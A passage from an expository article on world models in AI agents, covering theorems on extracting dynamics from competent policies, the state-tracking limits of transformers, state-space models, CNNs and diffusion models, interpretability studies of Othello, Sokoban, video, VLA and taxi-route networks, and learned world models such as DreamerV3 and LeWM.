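These results are striking, and the theorems don't explain them. Some of the accuracy may come from the extraction. P-learning fits a new network to the Q-values, and that network may favor simple, smooth dynamics, which suit an arm. In a second experiment, with a simulated car in a valley, the experimenters trained one agent on position goals and another on velocity goals. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models also share most of their errors, and the common extraction method could be one reason.

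They also varied the size of the Reacher network and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its extracted model. Bigger networks did better on both, so the correlation doesn't show that the accurate model caused the good performance. P-learning requires Q-values, so it can't be applied to policies that only copy demonstrations.

### Do real agents meet the competence premise?

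Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent meets the required success rate on every goal. They consider deterministic, memoryless policies, which choose actions using only the current state and the goal. If such a policy is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 it falls short of the required success rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, a web agent may reliably log in and fill baskets but be unable to predict what happens on the returns page, and one such gap is enough to invalidate a guarantee that covers every goal.

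This is a fair objection to raising n without limit while δ stays fixed. It is a weaker objection to Theorem 1 at a fixed depth. The proof there uses only n either-or goals for each transition, so the agent doesn't have to be good at everything. The new result also doesn't cover agents that remember their history.

Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, starting with the ones that matter most, such as the log-in step. Their error bound is

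$$|\hat P - P| \le \frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

The first part shrinks faster with goal depth than the bound in Theorem 1 does, but the second part stays constant, at 0.031 when δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5. The procedure also takes the true probability as an input, so it can only check an agent against transitions whose probabilities engineers already know.

A more basic worry is that the proof uses unusual goals. An agent that bets well on how often a shove will succeed must in some sense encode the probability that a shove succeeds, and the theorem makes this precise. It is less clear that ordinary competence, such as clearing a table in reasonable time, requires the same information. Someone could offer the 50-shove bet to a vision-language-action model like OpenVLA, which accepts text, but the model's training on demonstrations has given it no reason to treat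 its first move as a bet. If that move is arbitrary, the probability estimate derived from it will be too.

Extraction would also take a very large number of questions. The test environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50-trial bets and a binary search for the switching point, extraction takes about 12,000 questions. An arm with six joints, each with ten positions, has a million states. With five actions, that makes 5 trillion combinations, even without including the mug. Most are physically impossible, but someone has to know which ones to skip. Someone also has to supply the list of states, since the bets refer to them by name. The procedure can fill in the numbers of a model whose states people have already defined, but it can't discover that weight is the variable that matters.

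### Encoded is not the same as used

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they state that this doesn't show the agent uses the model to plan. The conference proceedings list the paper under a different title, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), which is easier to misread as a claim about planning.

Suppose an engineer works out the right opening move for every possible bet about the mug and stores the answers in an enormous table. The table passes the competence test on those bets, and an experimenter can recover P from it. Yet nothing in the table computes where a mug will slide, because the engineer did all the predicting beforehand. For a rich environment, a trained network is far too small to store such a table, so it must compress the answers, and a transition function would be a compact way to do that. This makes an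 internal model plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that the network has one, so researchers have to look for evidence inside it.

The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. A robot might predict perfectly how mugs behave but plan badly, and its poor choices would not reveal how good its model is. Even a perfect extraction yields only transition probabilities, which in general are not enough to answer counterfactual questions.

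The theorem weakens one argument for policies without world models, which is that they spare engineers the trouble of learning a model. To handle long and varied goals, a robot has to learn the dynamics during training anyway. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build explicit models. Someone who agrees with Brooks could instead conclude that nobody needs to design a model, since training a good enough policy produces one.

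## What transformers, CNNs, RNNs and diffusion models can compute

A network can learn a world model only if it can carry out the calculations the model requires. Some predictions depend on a long chain of steps, each using the result of the one before, but several popular architectures perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

### Five cups

Suppose five identical lidded cups stand in a row, and only the one in position 5 is full. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 2 and 4. The full cup ends up in position 3. If the first two swaps were reversed, it would end up in position 1, so counting how often each swap happened isn't enough. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses a version of this puzzle with numbered balls as an example of *state tracking*, working out the state of the world after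 a sequence of updates. A software agent has the same problem when a program repeatedly swaps the values of five variables.

A nonlinear RNN can solve the puzzle with one layer. Its hidden state encodes which of the 120 arrangements is current, and its update rule encodes the result of each of the ten possible swaps, which makes 1,200 cases however long the game lasts. Long games take more time, because 10,000 swaps require 10,000 updates, one after another.

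A transformer takes in the whole list of swaps at once, so the number of sequential steps it performs depends on its number of layers, not the length of the list. It can save steps by combining swaps in pairs. The first round turns swaps 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, swaps 3 and 4 into another, and so on, and each later round combines the results in pairs. Ten rounds handle about 1,000 swaps, and twenty handle about a million. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that transformers can do this for any deterministic system with finitely many states, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

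### Why a fixed number of layers is probably not enough

Complexity theorists describe parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of one fixed depth can solve for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length. Each gate can take any number of bits and check whether at least k of them are 1. The class NC1 allows only two inputs per gate but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The five-cup puzzle is in NC1 because its swaps can be combined in pairs. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is among the hardest problems in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve every problem in that class.

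*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only TC0 problems in one pass, if the number of bits in its internal numbers grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the limit to far higher precision than is practical. So no such transformer can track five cups through arbitrarily long sequences of swaps, unless TC0 and NC1 are the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

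Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit applies only to large enough inputs. A transformer deep enough for twenty rounds of pairing could follow a million swaps, so the theorem doesn't explain mistakes on a few hundred swaps.

Some puzzles that look similar have fixed-depth solutions. To find out whether a light is on, a network can count how often someone flipped the switch and check whether the count is odd. Four cups also have a fixed-depth solution, because their rearrangements break down into counters of this kind, while those of five cups don't. Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution for a robot that moves left and right along a corridor of any length with a wall at each end.

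Training doesn't always find solutions that work at every sequence length. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 updates. For each system, including rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate. But on the light-switch problem, accuracy dropped on longer sequences and on sequences with an unusual number of flips. The transformers had probably learned which counts are odd only for counts common in training. An LSTM, a type of nonlinear RNN, stayed perfectly accurate.

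Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal found that transformers needed more layers for longer sequences even on a puzzle that TC0 circuits can solve. Either transformers can't represent a fixed-depth solution or they have trouble learning one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) has since proved that an idealized transformer can represent a solution to every finite-state puzzle of this type, which suggests that learning is the problem.

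### Recurrent networks that run in parallel

State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are RNNs with a linear update, which makes them faster to train:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

Here h is the hidden state and x the input. In Mamba the matrix A is diagonal, so each update multiplies every number in the hidden state by its own factor. The combined effect of a thousand updates on one number is an ordinary product of its factors, and a fixed-depth circuit can calculate all these products at once. S4 uses the same matrix at every step, which allows a similar shortcut. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal used these shortcuts to prove that both models have the transformer's limit, even though they look recurrent.

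A diagonal matrix also can't exchange two numbers. DeltaNet, a newer linear RNN, uses the matrix I − βkkᵀ, where k is a unit vector that depends on the input. With β = 2 and k = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2, this matrix swaps the first and third numbers and leaves the rest alone, just as swapping cups 1 and 3 does. If the designer restricts β to at most 1, no choice of k produces an exact swap.

The 2026 benchmark StateBench tests the difference. It trains networks with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tests them on up to 64,000. The table compares transformers with a Gated DeltaNet whose β can be as high as 2.

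| Kind of update | Example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | Accurate at training lengths, worse on longer sequences | Accurate at all lengths |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Accurate at training lengths, worse on longer sequences | Accurate at all lengths |
| Change a value using itself | x = x + 5 | Fails on longer sequences | Accurate at all lengths |
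| Exchange two values | swap x and y | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Accurate up to about ten times the training length |

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) notes that linear RNNs do worse at recalling details from earlier in the input because their memory has a fixed size. They can also have trouble when the state is partly hidden. For example, if someone lifts a cup and finds it empty, the robot has to rule out every arrangement in which that cup was the full one. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) analyzes how linear RNNs fail when an observation eliminates possibilities in this way.

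Nonlinear RNNs can, under standard assumptions, solve even harder problems, but they are harder to run in parallel. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the circuit depth needed for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens. The depth would be proportional to 16 to 20 for circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, compared with 256 to 400 for nonlinear RNNs. In the paper's experiments, only nonlinear RNNs did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected.

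### Writing down the intermediate steps

A transformer can overcome this limit if it writes down the arrangement after each swap and reads it back, because each new pass then needs only the latest arrangement and the next swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that transformers can simulate any finite-state system if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length. With polynomially many steps, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), they can compute anything that polynomial-size circuits can. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that they can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited. Engineers can also supply the rounds of pairing by running the same layers repeatedly before the network outputs anything, with more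 repetitions for longer inputs.

A rollout has the same form as these written steps, since the world model takes in its own previous output, but that output has to include the arrangement. A video model predicting the next frame draws the same five identical cups whichever one is full, so feeding its frames back in doesn't tell it which cup is full. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about objects that move out of view. A model with a complete state needs little computation for each step forward, but one that has lost track of an object has to replay everything since the last reliable observation. The paper suggests that this may help explain why video generators often produce physically inconsistent scenes.

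A model that can write down its steps can still get them wrong. On StateBench, the language models Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna did well at setting and overwriting values. On the two harder kinds of update, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Small error rates add up quickly in tasks like these. A model that gets each swap right 99.9% of the time gets 1,000 in a row right only 37% of the time.

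### A CNN in a maze

A CNN's limit is easier to see and doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. A 3×3 filter computes each cell's new value from that cell and its eight neighbors, so information travels at most one cell per layer in each direction. After L layers, each output depends only on a square 2L + 1 cells wide, called its *receptive field*.

Suppose a robot's map shows a straight corridor 60 cells long, and the network has to determine whether anything blocks it. The ends are 59 cells apart, so a crate at one end can't affect the output at the other until layer 59. An output in the middle can depend on both ends by layer 30, when its receptive field is 61 cells wide.

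If the same 60-cell path winds through a 15×15 maze, every output can depend on the whole map after 14 layers, but the network still has to trace the path. The simplest method is to mark the start and then, at each layer, mark every open cell next to a marked one. This takes 59 layers to reach the other end, or 30 if the marks spread from both ends and meet. A shallower network would need a more complicated method.

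Designers can extend a CNN's reach by shrinking the map between layers or spacing out the cells that each filter covers. They can also apply the same layer repeatedly, which turns the CNN into a kind of RNN and lets it run more steps on a bigger maze. A well-studied network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban works this way.

Attention can connect distant cells directly. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) explains that L layers of attention can follow connections up to 3ᴸ steps long, so four layers could cover 59 steps. A more general construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) solves connectivity for any graph with n points in 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 30 layers for 60 cells. Doubling the number of cells adds only two layers, compared with 60 for a CNN that marks the path one cell at a time.

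### Denoising a whole trajectory at once

A diffusion model can generate a robot's future states in two ways. It can denoise one state, add it to the history and repeat this for the next one, as in an ordinary rollout. Or it can start with noise in place of all 60 future states and denoise them together.

In the second method, the states fit together because the network has learned from real trajectories what neighboring states look like, not because it computes state 21 from state 20. If a draft has the mug at 12 cm in one state and at 30 cm a moment later, the next round of denoising tends to move the two positions closer together. A denoiser with six layers of width-3 filters can pass information six states further along the trajectory each round, so ten rounds are enough to connect the two ends. The designer can fix the first state to match the present. The resulting trajectory usually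 looks coherent, but it may still contain a jump that no action could produce.

Denoising the whole trajectory together lets the end of a plan influence its beginning, which helps in reaching a goal but can also make the plan too optimistic. Suppose the designer fixes the last state with the mug at 20 cm, and the model fills in a soft shove. That trajectory is realistic only if the mug is empty, so fixing the last state has in effect added the assumption that it is. If the mug is full, it will stop at 5 cm.

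Extra rounds of denoising may not give a diffusion model extra steps of reasoning. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* proves that a well-trained diffusion model with a TC0 network and a fixed-size output can solve only TC0 problems, even with infinitely many rounds. The model's output approaches the correct distribution so quickly that a fixed number of rounds would do nearly as well, and a fixed number of passes through a fixed-depth network has a fixed total depth. Consistent with this, depth estimates from images barely change between 5 and 100 rounds. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a mistake about one hidden cup would hardly change an average over the whole image.

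The theorem covers a model that takes in a list of swaps and outputs only the final arrangement, but not one that outputs the arrangement after every swap, since that output grows with the list. So the theorem doesn't settle what trajectory diffusion, the version most useful to robots, can compute.

The limit also depends on good training. *Perfect diffusion is TC0* (2025) reaches the same limit for language models, but its full title adds that "Bad diffusion is Turing-complete". A network that doesn't have to estimate the true distribution at every round can presumably use its drafts to store intermediate results. *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion* (2025) argues that continuous diffusion can reach TC1, a class that includes the five-cup puzzle. This claim is about what some setting of the network's numbers could do, so it doesn't contradict a limit on well-trained models.

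### What a planner can make up for

Some architectures have limits that remain no matter how many times they run. An RNN's hidden state has a fixed size, so it can't store an unlimited list of facts, and a Mamba layer can't exchange two numbers in its hidden state. A transformer's fixed depth and a CNN's limited reach only limit what they can compute in a single pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* stresses that a transformer has the same number of layers every time it runs, but a system can run it more times for longer problems.

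A planner adds sequential depth each time it rolls the model forward. If it rolls a 12-layer model forward 60 times, the last prediction has gone through 720 layers in sequence, and each pass has to predict the result of only one action. Trying a thousand candidate plans in parallel doesn't add depth, so a longer horizon and a wider search are not interchangeable.

This can give planners an advantage over policies that choose each action in one pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* constructs decision problems in which even a nearly optimal policy needs long chains of computation. It also cites results from the board game Hex, where more search improved play at every level of training. The theorem covers worst cases, though, such as predicting colliding billiard balls exactly, which can take arbitrarily many steps because the balls can in principle carry out any computation. A robot clearing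 a counter rarely has to predict more than a few collisions before it can look again.

Rolling the model forward doesn't help if the robot is wrong about the present. If a transformer has to compute in one pass which cup is full after 10,000 swaps, every candidate plan will start from that answer, even if it is wrong. The robot can instead update a stored arrangement of the cups after each swap and plan from that.

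## What researchers have found inside trained networks

A network deep enough to track the five cups won't necessarily learn to do it, because training rewards accurate predictions and there may be other ways to make them. To find out what a network has learned, researchers look for the state of the world in its *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

### Probes and interventions

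Suppose an engineer suspects that the kitchen robot's network encodes the mug's weight once it has received images of a first shove. The engineer runs the robot with many mugs of known weight, records the activations, and trains a probe on the recordings. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer k, such as "full" or "empty", a linear probe multiplies the activations g by a list of coefficients w_k and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total:

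$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_k \; w_k \cdot g$$

If the probe is right about mugs that weren't in its training data, the activations contain information about weight.

Reading the mug's weight from the network's activations doesn't prove that the network computes it. The images show how far the mug slid, so a flexible probe could calculate the weight from the distance even if the robot's network never does. Researchers check for this by training the same probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network, and measuring how much worse it does. A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds that when probes can read several different descriptions of the state from the same activations, probing can't show which one the network uses.

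*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that it takes an intervention to establish that a network uses the information. The engineer changes the activations while the network runs and watches the output. For an empty mug, the engineer could subtract w_empty and add w_full. If the robot now pushes twice as hard, its network uses the weight. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because the network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere. Researchers also *ablate* activations by setting them to zero, or *patch* them by copying in values from a different run. Any large enough edit can disrupt a network, so a good experiment includes random edits of the same size for comparison.

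### Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each move is recorded as one of 60 squares. The lists contain no description of the board or of the rule that a move can flip the opponent's discs. The network still learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, and probes could read the contents of each square from its activations.

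These probes were nonlinear, so they might have computed the board state rather than read it from the network's activations. The researchers therefore also changed the activations to match a different position, for example one where a disc had changed color. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal in the new position. This is good evidence that it had been using its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

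*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that a linear probe is enough if discs are labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The network represents discs this way, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. With these labels, linear probes are 90.8% accurate per square after the first layer and 99.5% accurate in the last few, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). Even at 99.5%, a probe will get all 64 squares right only about 73% of the time if errors are independent.

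Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiment to seven language models and concluded that they all learn the board layout. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether Othello networks use the board for anything besides choosing moves. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a few examples. They then checked whether the networks gave the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their transformer scored 0.703, while one that had never been trained on Othello scored 0.708. The Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both.

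So a network can use the board to choose moves without relying on the board when learning a new task. An engineer who finds a variable for an object's weight in a robot's network should therefore test that variable again after training the robot on a new chore.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

The best-understood case is the Sokoban network from the last section. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned to play through reinforcement learning, without a separate world model or search procedure. It has three layers, which run three times before every move.

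In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that the network would encode, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never). The network's hidden state is a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer, so a probe needs only 160 coefficients, 32 for each of the five options. These probes predicted the pushes far better than probes trained on the board itself. The predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting.

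To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. When they made these edits in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

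Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network of the same design in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they could read its plan without a probe. The hidden state has 96 *channels*, each assigning one number to every square. In a "box right" channel, a high number on a square means a box there will be pushed right. The researchers classified 59 channels as storing the plan. Erasing what these had stored from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

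They also worked out how the network builds a plan:

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets mark the first squares of possible routes.
2. Other filters copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker filters turn corners.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same filters carry these back along a route and erase it.
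4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The filters in step 2 encode part of a transition function, namely that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. Richens and colleagues experimented on agents that had explicit models from the start, whereas the Sokoban network shows that an agent built without a model can acquire at least part of one.

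Understanding the mechanism also let the researchers get the network to solve a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards. They did this by multiplying the route-extending filters by 1.4.

Sokoban is unusually easy to study, because nothing is random or hidden and researchers can use the network's grid to decide where to look. Even so, 21 of the 96 channels have no label. Probes can also mislead, because those trained to read the agent's path in this study gave weight to channels that only correlated with it. Edits based on these probes redirected the agent 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the path channels.

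### Physics in video models

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) probed two kinds of network trained on video. V-JEPA 2 is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict the encodings of missing or future parts of a video. VideoMAE-v2 learns to fill in missing pixels.

The probes had to distinguish ordinary videos from impossible ones, such as those in which an object vanishes. In V-JEPA 2, their accuracy was close to chance in the early layers, jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, and fell again toward the output. In videos of a single rolling ball, probes could read the ball's speed from the first layers, but not its direction until about a third of the way through.

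A physics engine stores direction in one or two numbers, but Joseph and colleagues found it spread across many components of a trained network. They trained a probe for direction, removed the component it used, and repeated this on what was left until no direction information remained, which took 40 to 50 rounds. Editing a single component left the direction more than 80° from the target, while editing all of them together brought it within half a degree.

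The researchers measured these results by decoding the direction again with probes, so the edits show how the network encodes direction, but not that it would predict a different path for the ball. A separate experiment gives better evidence about where the computation happens. When the researchers suppressed short-range attention in the layers where direction first appears, the R² of the direction readout (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on impossible videos fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, while accuracy at classifying still images barely changed.

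Joseph and colleagues conclude that these networks have no compact physical variables that they reuse across tasks, partly because the networks represent the ball's direction and whether an event is impossible in almost entirely separate components. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a network could use the direction to compute whether an event is impossible and store the answer elsewhere. Even so, an engineer would have to change dozens of components at once to correct the ball's direction. The researchers also studied only the encoders, which take in video without actions, so they didn't test whether V-JEPA 2 can predict the effect of a push.

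### Vision-language-action models

VLAs are built on language models, so researchers can compare their internal vectors with the vectors for words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this method to find features related to speed and direction. They altered the behavior of OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a real robot arm by changing these features, without retraining either model.

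In the kitchen, an engineer might use these features to slow the arm near the glass. But the features concern the robot's own movements. They don't show that the network predicts where the mug will go, because a policy could have a working speed control without predicting that.

Finding predictions in a VLA may also be harder than in a game network, because the VLA's activations cover a mixture of image patches, words and joint positions. Researchers often average over all of these before training a probe. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging destroyed information that was critical for the robot's actions, even though the averages looked like good summaries by the usual measure. The same paper uses patching to trace how changes in the wording of an instruction affect two newer VLAs, and reports no known earlier study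 that did this. So research on the insides of VLAs is still at an early stage and has mostly examined what controls the actions.

### A street map of Manhattan

Accurate predictions don't guarantee a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best network chose legal turns 99% of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map that its routes implied, it looked little like Manhattan, and route planning broke down when they forced the taxi to take detours. They concluded that the networks' world models were incoherent.

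Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same networks in *World Modeling in Transformers* and reached a different conclusion about the best one, which was trained on random walks. They averaged its activations at each intersection, and the resulting vectors identified the taxi's current intersection almost every time. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the vector for its real intersection and adding the vector for another one near the destination. The network then produced the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they used vectors for random intersections and 0% without the edit.

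On this evidence, the network contains a good map but sometimes gets the taxi's position wrong. Its more than 4,500 intersection vectors overlap because they share a small part of its activation space. On unusual trips, when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, the signal for the true intersection weakens. Another intersection's vector can then become the strongest, and the network picks a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual location. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of detour trips that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their diagnosis, although more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed.

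The other two networks had trained on shortest paths or on slightly noisy versions of them, and for these the original verdict holds up.

| Training routes | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Street connections readable | Success on trips with detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

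The noisy-path network is as large as the random-walk network, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. The difference matters for robots that learn from demonstrations, because people usually demonstrate a task efficiently. A robot trained only on neat, successful shoves may learn as little about the rest of the kitchen as the shortest-path networks learned about Manhattan.

Even the random-walk network isn't faithful in the sense used here, because its latent state doesn't always track the taxi's location. An engineer who extracted its map would have an accurate map of Manhattan but couldn't use it to predict the network's illegal turns.

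### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The transformer's answers fitted a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these formulas, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities produced answers that fitted Newton's law.

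The comparison isn't quite fair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbit gives almost no information about the planet's mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas don't include distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the transformer's setup. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a vector with random starting values, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbors. The network learned this only roughly, and without an accurate map of space it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues instead fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors build up over long predictions, which they countered by adding noise to the inputs during training.

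Their network still didn't become Newtonian when it received 100 past positions. Probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions as input, the results were reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. There is a simple reason to expect this. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

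$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where a_t is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that receives only two positions has to work out something like a_t, whereas one that receives 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The two groups agree that a network can predict orbits well without using forces. The reply shows that design choices affect which kind of model a network learns, so an engineer can push a standard transformer toward a particular kind without programming in the law of gravity. But its evidence comes only from probes, so it doesn't prove that the network uses the force it encodes. The ellipse-fitting network made more accurate long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. A robot would need that ability to answer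 questions such as "What if the mug were empty?"

### Recovering a model from a large robot network

Whether an engineer can use these methods to get a usable model out of a large VLA depends on the purpose. To set off an alarm before a hard shove, the robot needs only a probe that reads the mug's weight reliably, whether or not the policy uses that information. To correct the robot's behavior by editing the policy's internal estimate of the mug's weight, the engineer also needs interventions that show the policy uses that estimate. To prove that a plan is safe, the engineer would need every variable that affects the outcome and the rules that update them all.

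The alarm seems feasible. Training a linear probe takes little compute, and most of the work is in getting the labels. In Othello and Sokoban, the program that runs the game supplies the true state automatically, but in a kitchen someone has to weigh mugs and measure how slippery the counter is. A simulator can also supply labels, but someone must then check that the probe still works on the real robot. The engineer also has to think of probing for weight. Liu and colleagues point out that probing requires knowing in advance what to look for, and the Othello work shows that even a sensible guess, such as black and white, can be wrong.

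Recovering the full set of rules is much harder. For the Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand, building on several earlier studies of the same design. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks using a simple automatic labeling method, so researchers don't have to start from scratch with each network. Language models are also making the work faster. Beckmann and colleagues used them throughout their research and say this let them try a wider range of hypotheses. But a VLA is far larger than the Sokoban network, works with cameras and contact forces, and may change whenever someone trains it on a new task. Even in the Sokoban network, more than half of the 37 channels that don't store the plan have no label, although these 37 channels affect how many levels the network solves.

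## How well learned world models predict the results of actions

Finding a world model inside a policy takes a lot of investigation, but engineers can directly test a model they build as a separate component. They give it a sequence of actions, carry out the same actions in the real environment, and compare its predictions with what happens. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), such a model must preserve the right state, respond correctly to different actions, and make predictions that improve the agent's behavior. There is good evidence that recent models improve behavior, but much less evidence that they preserve the right state.

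### What keeps information in the latent state

Most of these models predict the next latent state, and they differ mainly in what stops the encoder from discarding information.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct the observation from its latent state and to predict the reward. Part of the latent state is random, so the model can represent 5 cm and 20 cm as separate outcomes for the mug. A policy then trains on the model's rollouts. When the researchers blocked one training signal at a time, they found that DreamerV3 depends mainly on reconstruction. Training for reconstruction makes the latent state keep a lot of information, including irrelevant details such as the pattern on the counter.

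TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and doesn't reconstruct its observations. It predicts the next latent state, the reward and the total future reward, and uses these predictions to plan. Its training does little to preserve information that doesn't affect the reward. If a robot is rewarded only for moving mugs, its model may not represent the spoons.

JEPAs, which learn to predict encodings, can do without both images and rewards as targets. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained one called LeWM with a loss that has only two terms:

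$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here ẑ is the predicted latent state and z is the encoding of the actual next frame. The SIGReg term stops the encoder from giving every frame the same latent state, which would make prediction trivial. It projects a batch of latent states, Z, onto 1,024 random directions and penalizes the encoder if the values along each direction don't form a bell curve. LeWM has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one GPU. To plan, it searches for actions whose predicted latent state is close to the encoding of a goal image. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder.

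Action-conditioned video generators predict video frames, so people can watch the predicted results of an action. They can also learn from ordinary footage. Yilun Du, who builds such systems for robots, argues in Harvard's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination* that internet video contains rich information about the physical world, while language contains little of it. But generating video is slow, and the frames include many details that don't affect the plan.

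### Learning Minecraft from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without letting it play the game. They used 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond.

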